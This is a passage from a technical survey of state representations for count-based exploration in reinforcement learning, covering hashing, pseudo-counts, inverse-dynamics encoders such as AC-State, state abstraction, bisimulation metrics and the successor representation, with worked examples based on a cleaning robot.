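Tang and colleagues instead added random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to each output before passing it to the decoder. The noisy ranges for 0.6 and 0.7 then largely overlap. Two outputs are reliably distinguishable only if they differ by at least 0.6, and outputs between 0 and 1 that are this far apart fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so they round to different bits. Another term in the training objective pushes every output towards 0 or 1. Without it, a unit that the decoder doesn't need could stay near 0.5 and its bit could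 flip at random.

A code long enough to redraw a screen is too detailed for counting, so Tang and colleagues used SimHash, the random-plane rule, to reduce the 256 bits to 64. The shorter code also drifts less during training, but similar screens often still get different codes. If half of the 256 bits are ones and two screens' codes differ in a single bit, SimHash gives them the same 64-bit code only about 16 percent of the time.

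| Average score | BASS | Autoencoder | Pseudo-counts (CTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 28.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Frostbite | 3,150 | 5,214 | 1,450 |
| Gravitar | 604 | 482 | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 238 | 75 | 3,439 |
| Solaris | 1,201 | 4,467 | – |
| Venture | 616 | 445 | 369 |

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the learned code scored higher than the hand-made BASS on three games and lower on the other three, but the autoencoder's figures come from only three runs per game. The learned code had the best Frostbite score of all the methods compared, but on Montezuma's Revenge it scored less than a third of what BASS did.

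The gap between 75 and 3,439 on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence about representations, because the two methods used different learning algorithms. The pseudo-count score came from an algorithm that stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, while Tang and colleagues used TRPO, which learns from each batch once. When Bellemare and colleagues gave the same pseudo-count bonus to A3C, which also discards old experience, it scored only 142. The comparison with BASS is fairer because both methods used TRPO.

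A faithful description of the screen can hurt an agent, and an experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests why. When they added enemy positions to SmartHash, the score fell from 5,661 to 1,672 because the agent collected bonuses by watching enemies move from a distance. With random numbers in the same entries, the agent scored 3,112, so accurate enemy positions were worse than noise. An autoencoder has to record those positions because it can't redraw the screen without them.

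### When counts grow at the wrong speed

A pseudo-count can rank states correctly and still be too high or too low. Ali Taïga and colleagues worked out what harm each error does by using pseudo-counts instead of exact cell counts in their analysis of MBIE-EB on cells, described earlier.

If pseudo-counts rise too slowly, the bonus stays high and the agent over-explores, which wastes samples but does little other harm. When every pseudo-count is a quarter of the true count, the bonus doubles and the upper limit on the number of poor steps becomes four times as large. The low counts in the Freeway test are an example of this error.

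If pseudo-counts rise too fast, the bonus fades before the agent has learned enough. The agent then under-explores, and may never find the better policy. Suppose every pseudo-count is 1/p times the true count, with p less than 1. The guarantee, which normally holds with probability 1−δ, now holds only with probability

1 − δ/2 − K(δ/(2K))ᵖ,

where K is the number of cells times the number of actions times m, MBIE-EB's cap on useful tries. On the sixteen-square floor with four actions, take m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Pseudo-counts 25 percent too high reduce the guaranteed probability from 95 to about 50 percent. At a third too high, nothing remains of it. Real agents have more slack than this, because the theoretical β is much larger than they need, but the two errors are far from symmetrical.

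Unfortunately, grouping pushes pseudo-counts in the dangerous direction. Ali Taïga and colleagues show that a density model implies an abstraction of its own, which merges two states if the model always gives them nearly the same probability and raises both by nearly the same amount. One might expect the pseudo-count of a state to be at most the count of its cell. In fact it is higher. For a cell of G states with M visits out of n, where the model treats all states in the cell identically,

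N = M × [1 + (G−1)(M+1) / (G(n−M))].

If the robot has spent 10 of its 100 steps in a block of four squares, each square gets a pseudo-count of 10.9, which is nearly right. At 50 steps each square gets 88, and at 90 steps it gets 704. This happens because the model divides the block's probability equally among the four squares, so no square's probability can exceed one quarter. Each new visit therefore raises a square's probability only slightly, which the pseudo-count formula treats as a sign of many past visits. The error is largest where the robot spends most of its time, and it applies equally to squares in the block that the robot has never entered.

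Ali Taïga and colleagues derived a corrected count that exactly equals the cell's count but requires updating the density model twice per step. The correction made no significant difference in their own test, a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner. The density model in this test gave all squares in a room the same probability, so the bonus led the agent from room to room but didn't help it explore inside one. For that, the agent relied on random moves. It failed completely when it made too few, but when it made enough, it collected more reward in the first 10,000 steps than an agent with exact counts and worked over a wider range of β.

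### Small objects and busy backgrounds

The main objection to reconstruction is that a decoder's training error is a sum over pixels, so whatever fills the image dominates it. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels containing a ball 3 pixels wide and 3 high, leaving out the ball adds no more squared error than getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 5 percent of the ball's contrast. An encoder with limited room will therefore reduce the error more by using that room for the background.

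Okada and Taniguchi (2020) call this "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. They observed it in Dreamer, an agent that learns an autoencoder and a model of how the encoder's output changes over time, then trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. In five simulated robot tasks, Dreamer's reconstructions omitted or misplaced small or thin objects that the tasks depended on. These experiments measured control, not count-based exploration. However, an encoder that drops an object can give screens with and without it the same representation, as a coarse brightness grid can, even when the object is a hazard.

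Okada and Taniguchi's remedy was to remove the decoder. Their version trains the encoder so that a second network can match each encoded state to its own image among many others. It beat Dreamer on all five tasks. They also needed to predict several steps ahead and crop the images at random. Removing the decoder alone isn't enough, since an earlier matching objective for Dreamer had done significantly worse than reconstruction.

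Cropping and shifting bring back part of the problem, because they can cut off a small object near the edge. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) avoids them. Its objective makes each number computed from the latent state (the agent's compressed description) agree with the corresponding number in the encoded image, and penalises different numbers for carrying the same information. On 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, it performed only about as well as DreamerV3, a later Dreamer with a decoder, but trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better than DreamerV3 on a new set of tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects, for example reducing a target to a third of its size.

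*Contrastive World Models* (2026) found the same pattern with distractions instead of small objects. Its decoder-free model matched reconstruction in clean scenes and did significantly better when the researchers added distractors or video backgrounds. These were small experiments on an older architecture. Together, the results suggest that reconstruction is a reasonable choice when the important objects are large and the background has few distractions, and a poor one otherwise.

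Defenders of reconstruction reply that a model without a decoder can also lose important information, since its training doesn't require it to represent the whole image. They prefer to keep the decoder and change what it reconstructs. *TaskSense* (2026) filters irrelevant regions out of the image before it reaches the model. Dreaming and R2-Dreamer both train their policies on imagined sequences without a decoder, although *TaskSense* argues that planning by imagination needs one. *StarWM* (2026) uses learned attention to limit reconstruction to the relevant regions, and it clearly outperformed ordinary reconstruction under visual distractions. However, its attention works on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for the tiny objects that prompted the objection to reconstruction.

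Both methods need something other than pixel error to determine which regions are relevant. They rely partly on inverse dynamics, which means training the model to infer the agent's action from successive observations. This favours the parts of the image that respond to the agent's actions.

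## Keeping only what the agent can affect

Suppose a television in the cleaning robot's building shows random static. Every picture on it is new, so a robot that earns a bonus for new images can keep earning it by sitting in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Training a model to redraw images doesn't solve it, because the static is part of what the model must redraw.

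*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the problem. The television may be on whatever the robot does, or the robot may hold the remote and get a new random picture whenever it presses a button. One remedy is to train the representation to keep only what the agent's actions can affect. The robot has no influence over a television that is always on, so the representation leaves out the static and all views from the same spot share one count. The remedy works much less well when the robot holds the remote.

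### When novelty beats information

Novelty can mislead an agent even if there are only four possible observations and the agent counts them exactly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Play doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display on, showing a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it learns nothing from the colours and digits. It can observe the alarm in both modes.

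Inspection is the better way to explore in the sense that an agent that has inspected can simulate everything it would have seen in play mode. It can generate display readings from the known rule and copy its record of the alarm. An agent in play mode can't simulate the result of the inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never ring.

Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N+1) for an observation it has already had N times. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so the bonuses over H steps add up to about 2√H. An agent in play mode that always presses the button for digit 1 collects about 3.4√H, because its observations are spread over three values. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the scoring period is at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection, so a better learning algorithm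 would only find such a policy sooner.

### Predicting the action

The inverse dynamics training mentioned in the previous section teaches an inverse model to infer the agent's action from successive observations. If a robot is one square further north in the second image, it probably moved north. Static on a television that is always on doesn't help with this prediction, so training an encoder on this task does little to make it record the static.

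Pathak and colleagues built a well-known exploration method, the intrinsic curiosity module, on this idea in 2017. An inverse model trains the encoder φ. Another model predicts the encoded next observation from the current one and the action, and the agent's bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′|s,a)‖².

If φ leaves out the static, the static causes no error and earns no bonus.

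Hou and colleagues tested this kind of curiosity on MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley. Without noise, the agent visited 90.9 percent of the state space. When they added a control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8 percent. This probably happened because the random readings are evidence that the agent used the control, so the inverse model benefits from encoding them, but they remain unpredictable however often the agent sees them.

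Inverse models can also discard too much. Suppose the robot moves around a ring of six positions, one step forward or back at a time, and the encoder merges opposite positions (1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6). A move from 1 to 2 now looks the same as a move from 4 to 5, but both are forward moves, so the model still predicts every action correctly. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) uses this ring to show that one-step prediction can merge places that are far apart. The usual response is to predict over several steps.

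### A formal definition and the PPE algorithm

To prove that an algorithm keeps the right information, we need an exact definition of what the agent can't affect. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, supply one by adding noise of this kind to an older model, the block MDP. In their exogenous block MDP, the state z consists of an endogenous part s and an exogenous part ξ, which change separately:

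T(z′|z,a) = T(s′|s,a) · T_ξ(ξ′|ξ).

The action a does not affect ξ, and ξ does not affect s. Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking past a pond. The agent's position is endogenous, while the ducks and ripples are exogenous. Efroni and colleagues also assume that two different states never produce the same observation, so a single image determines both s and ξ.

Their algorithm, PPE (Predictive Path Elimination), looks for one route to every endogenous state. A path is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and follows without reacting to what it sees. For each time step, PPE does the following:

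1. It extends every path it kept from the previous time step by every possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these longer paths at random, follows it, and records the last observation.
3. It trains a classifier to guess from that observation which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability across the observations, PPE treats them as leading to the same state and drops one.

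Suppose there are four paths. Two end in the same square, and the other two each end in a square of their own. For an image from the shared square, an ideal classifier gives each of the two paths that end there a probability of one half, so the average difference between their probabilities is 0. For any two paths that end in different squares, the average difference is 0.5. PPE merges paths when the difference is at most 5/8 divided by the number of paths, or about 0.16 here. The ducks don't affect the classifier's predictions, because they behave the same way whichever path the agent follows. If the agent could change course when it saw a duck, the ducks would help the classifier predict its path.

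Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of episodes PPE needs grows in proportion to S²A²H, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends partly on how many functions the classifier can choose from. S counts only endogenous states, so the variety of ducks can be unlimited. The guarantee requires endogenous transitions to be almost deterministic. On the sixteen-square floor with 20-step episodes, the robot's wheels could slip at most about once in 2,500 moves.

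PPE was tested on a combination lock, where each step has one correct action out of ten and a single mistake puts the main reward out of reach. It solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did not solve even the 5-step lock within 500,000 episodes, and with an added novelty bonus it solved only the 5- and 10-step locks. An explorer using a one-step inverse model failed at every length. PPE also learned the layout of a 7-by-7 grid world from images with five moving ellipses drawn over them. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it no longer merged any paths that led to different states.

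However, PPE is awkward for counting. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that PPE learns a different representation for each time step. The robot's visits to the same square at steps 3 and 10 therefore don't share a count. PPE also requires the agent to restart from nearly the same endogenous state in every episode.

### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues removed both restrictions with AC-State, which learns one encoder from a single continuous run. The encoder f assigns each observation x to one of a finite number of codes. A second network receives the codes of two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. The training loss is

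−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_t+k); k),

averaged over values of k from 1 to a limit K. Of all encoders that reach the lowest possible loss, AC-State looks for the one with the fewest codes. Without this requirement the encoder could simply copy the whole image. In practice, a bottleneck in the network replaces each output with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes.

Looking further ahead can expose a wrong merge. Suppose the robot on the ring can also stay where it is. If it starts at position 1 and is at position 5 two actions later, its first action must have been a step back. If it is at position 2 instead, its first action was to stay or step forward. Positions 2 and 5 therefore need different codes, although a one-step model could still merge them.

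Lamb and colleagues show that the best possible prediction depends only on the endogenous state, so keeping noise doesn't improve the encoder's predictions. They also argue that no encoder that groups observations more coarsely can predict as well. The proof assumes a finite number of endogenous states, deterministic transitions, actions that don't depend on the noise, and data that cover every state and action. It also assumes that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

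AC-State performed very well on a real robot arm. The arm moved at random between nine positions for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and bobbing toy birds. The table shows how well a separate network predicted the arm's position from the learned codes, and how much the transition probabilities estimated from those codes differed from the true ones.

| | Position identified | Error in transition probabilities |
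|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model filtered out the television but also merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts for this layout.

A maze experiment tested whether the codes could be used to count visits. The screen showed nine mazes, with the agent in one and randomly moving agents in the other eight, and some of the agent's actions sent it back to the start. The agent chose its goals with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is a code's visit count, and planned routes to them. With 25,000 samples it reached all 68 positions in its maze, compared with 20 when it used an autoencoder's representation. The method still needed a preset maximum number of codes, and with 50 instead of 80 the agent reached only 81 percent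 of the positions.

### Where prediction over several steps fails

Levine and colleagues found a gap in AC-State's proof. In their example, an agent at a starting state chooses left or right, passes through two states on the chosen side, and returns to the start. Its actions have no effect in the other states. Inferring the choice requires knowing which side the agent is on, but not whether it is in the first or the second state there. AC-State therefore merges the two states on each side, so the agent can't tell whether its next step leads back to the start.

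The example is periodic because the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of three steps. Levine and colleagues prove that in periodic environments AC-State can fail however many steps ahead it looks. Even without periodicity, it may have to look further ahead than Lamb and colleagues assumed. If the agent can get between any two states in at most D steps, looking D steps ahead isn't always enough. Levine and colleagues' upper bound on the number required is 2D² + D, which is 21 steps for D = 3.

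The proposed fix, ACDF, adds a second prediction to the training loss, in which a network predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Merging the two states on one side would make this prediction impossible, since the same code and action would sometimes lead to the start and sometimes not. On a periodic version of the nine-maze task, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19 of 20. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on the original version.

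Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases, because a single state in which the agent can stay put removes the periodicity. But the ring of six positions shows that even a correct result can be unhelpful. If the robot has to move at every step, it alternates between odd and even positions whatever it does, so whether its position is odd or even is exogenous by the formal definition. The merged pairs 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 capture everything the robot can control, and each action leads predictably from one pair to another, so ACDF does not split them either. If the charging dock is at position 1 and the stairwell at position 4, both get the same code and share a count.

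### Counting with continuous features

Inverse models often produce lists of real numbers instead of codes, so the agent needs a bonus that works on such lists. E3B, which Henaff and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

Here φ contains the features of the current observation, which come from an inverse model. The sum runs over the earlier observations in the same episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that makes C invertible.

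To see the connection with counting, suppose φ has one entry per square, with a 1 for the robot's current square and 0 everywhere else. Each visit to a square then adds 1 to that square's entry on the diagonal of C. After n visits the entry is n + λ, and all entries off the diagonal are zero. Inverting C turns n + λ into 1/(n + λ), so the bonus is

b = 1/(n + λ),

or about 1/n, which falls faster than the 1/√n of MBIE-EB.

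With other features, similar observations share part of their count. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) ten times. The bonus is then 0.1 for seeing them again, 10 for the completely new features (0, 1), and about 5 for (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between. In two dimensions, feature lists with the same bonus form an ellipse, so researchers call this an elliptical bonus.

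E3B resets C at the start of every episode. This makes sense if each episode has a new layout, because counts from earlier layouts would be misleading. But it also erases the long-term record that the agent needs to estimate danger.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests E3B with six network designs, five of which have a memory. In one task, the agent must find and remember an invisible path, since any step off the path sends it back. The table gives success rates for two of the memory designs.

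| | LSTM, no bonus | LSTM, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Small penalty for steps off the path | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Extra reward for progress along the path | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The bonus helped a great deal only if the network could remember what the agent had found. When the reward already taught the network what to remember, the bonus hindered the agent. In the penalty row, which is directly relevant to safety, a penalty of 1/128 per wrong step was enough to keep agents of every design in places they had learned were free of penalties, even though a perfect agent would never incur one. With the bonus, agents of most designs started to explore again.

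The study doesn't show that inverse-model features caused the gains. NovelD, a bonus that doesn't use them, did about as well in most of the comparisons. Neither bonus made much difference in a task where the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. The agent's actions have no influence on those symbols, so an encoder trained only to predict actions has no reason to keep them, yet the reward depends on them entirely. (The agents in the study could still learn the task because their memory networks were separate from the bonus encoder.)

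### A hazard that moves by itself

Dangerous objects can also be outside the agent's control. Suppose a forklift drives through the robot's building on its own route and can crush the robot. The forklift isn't exogenous in the formal sense, because its position affects whether the robot can still move after the next step, and the definition forbids the exogenous part of the state from influencing the endogenous part. A correct representation must therefore keep the forklift. Lamb and colleagues likewise include anything that affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle that blocks the robot arm.

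The guarantee for AC-State doesn't cover this case, though. It requires that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other, and a crushed robot can't return to its earlier states. Lamb and colleagues state that this assumption rules out unsafe environments and irreversible damage.

AC-State's training objective can also make the encoder drop the forklift. Suppose engineers collect data from random movements while the forklift stays in the next aisle. If two images show that the robot moved one square north, the action was "north" wherever the forklift was. Its position would help the inverse model only if the forklift had blocked or hit the robot. In data without any contact, an encoder that drops the forklift predicts actions just as well as one that keeps it, and the objective favours the encoder with fewer codes. The robot then has one count for both an empty aisle and an aisle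 with a forklift one metre away, so thousands of safe crossings make both look safe.

If the data came from a person steering the robot around the forklift, the forklift's position would help to predict the action. So would anything else the person reacted to, including the television, which is why the guarantees require actions that don't depend on exogenous noise.

This argument is based on the definitions and the training loss rather than on a measured failure. The ellipses, toy birds and neighbouring agents in the experiments above couldn't affect the agent. The grid world of Efroni and colleagues contained lava, but the lava stayed in one place, so the agent's position was enough to identify the danger.

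Viteri and colleagues give some theoretical evidence that an emphasis on control can make an agent neglect warnings. They analysed empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence later observations. In the alarm environment, the policies with the highest long-run average empowerment all skip the inspection, because the agent can choose the digit on the display but has no influence on the alarm.

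### Rewarding progress instead

Hou and colleagues leave the representation alone and change the bonus. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a model to predict the next observation and rewards the agent when the model improves. The bonus is

r = g(o,a) − ε,

where ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error, and g is a second network's estimate of what this figure was before the last update. In front of the television the error is large both before and after an update, so the bonus is close to zero. In an unfamiliar room the error falls, and the agent keeps earning a bonus until the model has learned what the room looks like.

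On MountainCar, learning progress held up far better than curiosity based on an inverse model when the agent could trigger the noise itself.

| Share of the state space visited | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Curiosity with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The drawback was lower coverage in the clean environment. Learning progress's lead over model disagreement under noise is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. In a 3D maze, learning progress explored more than every other method in both noisy versions and almost as much as the best one in the clean version.

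Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. Viteri and colleagues show that if the number of possible environments is finite, rewarding the total information gained always favours a policy that explores strictly better by their test. They also construct cases where other rewards based on information gain favour a worse policy.

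Learning progress handles a forklift the agent can't control better than an inverse model does. If the forklift follows a regular route, the agent earns a bonus for watching it while the model learns to predict its movements. But a small hazard still contributes little to the model's error, as it does in reconstruction, and the bonus doesn't measure how often the agent has visited a place. The bonus also falls to zero for a floor the model knows perfectly and for a machine whose movements it can never predict. Ignoring both is reasonable for exploration, but a robot that has to avoid harm needs to treat the machine very differently from the floor.

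## Keeping what matters for reward and later events

The machine and the floor differ in what can happen to a robot near them, which suggests another rule for merging states. Two states may share a cell if the difference between them never changes what the agent should do or the reward it can get. The representation can then leave out the time on the wall clock but must include the forklift.

### Five levels of merging

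*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five levels by what they preserve. To see how the levels differ, suppose a robot can go left or right in each of four states, A to D, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | reward 0, episode ends | reward 9, episode ends |
| B | reward 0, episode ends | reward 0, robot moves to D |
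| C | reward 5, episode ends | reward 9, episode ends |
| D | reward 0, episode ends | reward 10, episode ends |

Going right from B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot can collect D's reward one step later. The next table lists the levels from strictest to loosest.

| Level | What merged states must share | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards and transition probabilities to each cell, for every action | A, B, C, D |
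| All values | The value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | A, B, C, D |
| Optimal values | The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | AB, C, D |
| Best action and value | The best action and what it is worth | ABC, D |
| Best action | The best action | ABCD |

A and B have the same optimal values, but the reward comes immediately from A and later from B. Their values also differ under a poor policy, because if the robot goes left in D, going right from B yields no reward.

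The loosest level merges the most states but can lead to a worse plan. Suppose the robot starts at a junction where going left leads to D, and going right earns 0.1 and leads to A. Going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 8.2. If A and D share a cell, both routes seem to lead to the same place, so the robot goes right for the extra 0.1.

Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with merged states gives an optimal policy at all but the loosest of the five levels. Q-learning, which updates its value estimates after each step without a model of the environment, also finds an optimal policy at those four levels, but its estimates may never settle at the "best action and value" level. Going left in the cell ABC earns 0 or 5 depending on the actual state, so the estimate for "left" shifts whenever the robot visits the three states in different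 proportions.

That level is also risky for an agent that explores, because exploring means taking actions other than the best one. If going left in C led into the stairwell instead of earning 5, A, B and C could still share a cell. Going left safely in A would then make going left in C look safe.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the reduction in states with a small grid that has two extra variables, a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Any move that changes the counter carries a penalty of 1. The penalty for changing the colour varies by colour, but changing it never helps the agent. The optimal-values level keeps the colour, because it affects the penalty for a pointless action, and drops the counter. The "best action and value" level drops both. With d = 10, the first level reduces the 100 combinations of colour and counter to 10, and the second reduces them to 1.

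Merging states by their optimal values requires knowing those values first, which normally means solving the problem. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several related tasks, keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them, and using the same variables in new tasks. They warn that these variables may be insufficient if there are few solved tasks or the new task is unusual.

### Merging states that are only nearly alike

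Exact matches are rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let states share a cell if the relevant quantities differ by at most ε. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, merging by optimal values costs the agent at most

2ε/(1−γ)²

in long-run value. Merging by rewards and transition probabilities costs at most

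2ε(1 + γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³.

The number of states |S| appears here because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up.

Both limits are loose. With γ at 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20, so the first limit is informative only if ε is below 0.025. For the sixteen-square floor, the second is informative only if ε is below about 0.00008.

In the four-state example, dividing all rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. With an ε of 0.1, A, B and D can then share a cell. The first limit on the loss is 20, although no policy can earn more than 10, and the actual loss at the junction is 0.08. The formulas show that the loss vanishes as ε shrinks, but they are little help in choosing a practical ε. Ali Taïga and colleagues showed through their bounds that merging also reduces the number of samples the agent needs.

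### Bisimulation as a distance

Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that bisimulation can merge more states than the model level allows, although Walsh and colleagues use it as an example of that level.

A bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced in 2004, replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance:

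d(s,t) = max_a [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ].

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, P(·|s,a) is the distribution over next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, W is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. W uses d as the distance between next states, so d is defined in terms of itself. We can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

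In the example, A and D are 1 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. A and B are 18 apart, with 9 coming from the difference in immediate reward and 0.9 × 10 from the fact that B leads to D while A ends the episode. The metric therefore treats A and D as the closest pair, while merging by optimal values groups A with B. States a small distance apart are guaranteed to have similar optimal values, but distant states can have similar optimal values too.

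Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count metric-based methods as one of six main classes of representation learning. When nearby latent states have similar values, a network can estimate those values more easily and generalise better to new states.

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced DBC (Deep Bisimulation for Control), which trains an encoder to match such a metric. DBC takes pairs of observations from the agent's experience, encodes them as z₁ and z₂, and minimises

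(‖z₁−z₂‖₁ − |r₁−r₂| − γW(P̂₁,P̂₂))².

Here ‖z₁−z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two latent states, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next latent states. There is no decoder, so the encoder does not have to store the background. If two images show the robot in the same position in front of different videos, the rewards and later events are the same, so the target distance is zero.

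In experiments, DBC learned to control simulated robots despite moving distractors and natural videos in the background. In a highway-driving task, it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

### States that look alike under the current policy

DBC compares the rewards and transitions that the agent experiences under its current policy, instead of taking the maximum over actions. If the robot in the example always goes right, the distance between A and C is zero, and the encoder may merge them even though going left from each leads to different results.

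Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, show how such a merge can block a better policy. Suppose an agent reaches a common state nine times out of ten and a rare state otherwise. Its usual action earns the same in both, so the encoder merges them. A second action earns 2 in the common state but loses 20 in the rare one. The best policy uses the second action only in the common state. With the two states merged, the agent has to treat them alike, and always taking the second action earns

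0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2

on average. The agent also has little data that would reveal the mistake, since it hardly ever tries the second action in the rare state.

Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze on this pattern, with two corridors that the agent sees as images. At the end of either corridor, going right earns a reward of 1. Going up earns a large reward in the common corridor and a large penalty in the rare one. PPO gave both ends the same latent state and learned to go right every time, for a return of about 4.8. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, gave the two ends different latent states and reached a return of about 8.

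DeepSPI also trains a model to predict the reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and action. If both corridor ends have the same latent state, no single prediction of the reward for going up can be right for both, so training pushes the encoder to give them different latent states. DeepSPI includes the prediction errors in the objective that PPO clips, to keep the encoder and the policy from changing too much at once.

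The guarantee for the encoder has the form

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ K·d(φ(s₁),φ(s₂)) + ε,

where V is the value of a state under the updated policy, d is the distance between latent states, and K depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary. Two states with the same latent state can therefore differ in value by at most ε. This holds with probability at least 1−δ for states drawn from those the agent visits under its old policy.

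The conditions are demanding. The model's predictions must vary smoothly, and no action's probability may grow by a factor of 1/γ or more in one update (about 5 percent at γ = 0.95). The prediction errors must also be small. With ε at 0.5, δ at 5 percent and action probabilities growing by at most 2 percent, a weighted sum of the reward and transition errors must stay below about 0.0002. The practical algorithm discourages larger policy changes but doesn't prevent them.

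On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI did better overall than both plain PPO and PPO with the same prediction losses added in the ordinary way. But "safe" in this work means that an update doesn't make the expected return much worse. The guarantee can also fail in some rarely visited states, which could include those around the stairwell if the robot avoids it.

### Before the first reward

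The main objection to merging states by reward is that it fails when the agent most needs to explore. Suppose the cleaning robot hasn't found the dock, so every reward so far is zero. Setting every bisimulation distance to zero then solves the equation exactly, because each distance is 0 + γ × 0. An encoder that maps every image to the same latent state therefore has zero error. The whole building becomes one cell with one count, and the exploration bonus is equal everywhere, so it can't guide the robot to the reward it needs to learn a useful representation.

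DeepSPI also predicts the next latent state, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a latent state that never changes is perfectly predictable. Using recorded costs in place of rewards doesn't help either until the robot has fallen once, because every square has the same cost before then.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) examines this problem when rewards are mostly zero or nearly constant. One of its remedies is to add intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, to give the encoder a basis for distinguishing states. These rewards have their own weaknesses. For example, if the intrinsic reward is prediction error, the encoder again treats differences in television static as important.

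*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) instead introduces action-bisimulation, which builds a bisimulation-style distance from information about the agent's actions. Inverse models like AC-State require someone to choose how many steps to look ahead. Action-bisimulation carries the information back through time with a discount, so a wall can affect the representation before the robot reaches it. The method needs no rewards but, like AC-State, it could leave out a forklift that never came close to the robot during training.

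### Describing a state by what follows it

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps the idea that later events matter but doesn't use rewards. It describes a state s by how often the agent can expect to be in every state s′ from then on:

Ψ(s,s′) = E[Σ_t γᵗ · 1{S_t = s′} | S₀ = s].

The term 1{S_t = s′} is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. Two squares have similar descriptions if the same squares tend to follow them. Multiplying each entry by the reward in its state s′ and adding the results gives the value of s. The agent can therefore still use the description when it discovers rewards later, as long as its policy stays the same.

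Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020) found in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* that this description can also replace a visit count. The entries for any state eventually add up to 1/(1−γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95. But if every entry starts at zero, the sum, called the norm, is small at first and grows as the agent returns to the state. The agent can therefore use β divided by the norm as an exploration bonus.

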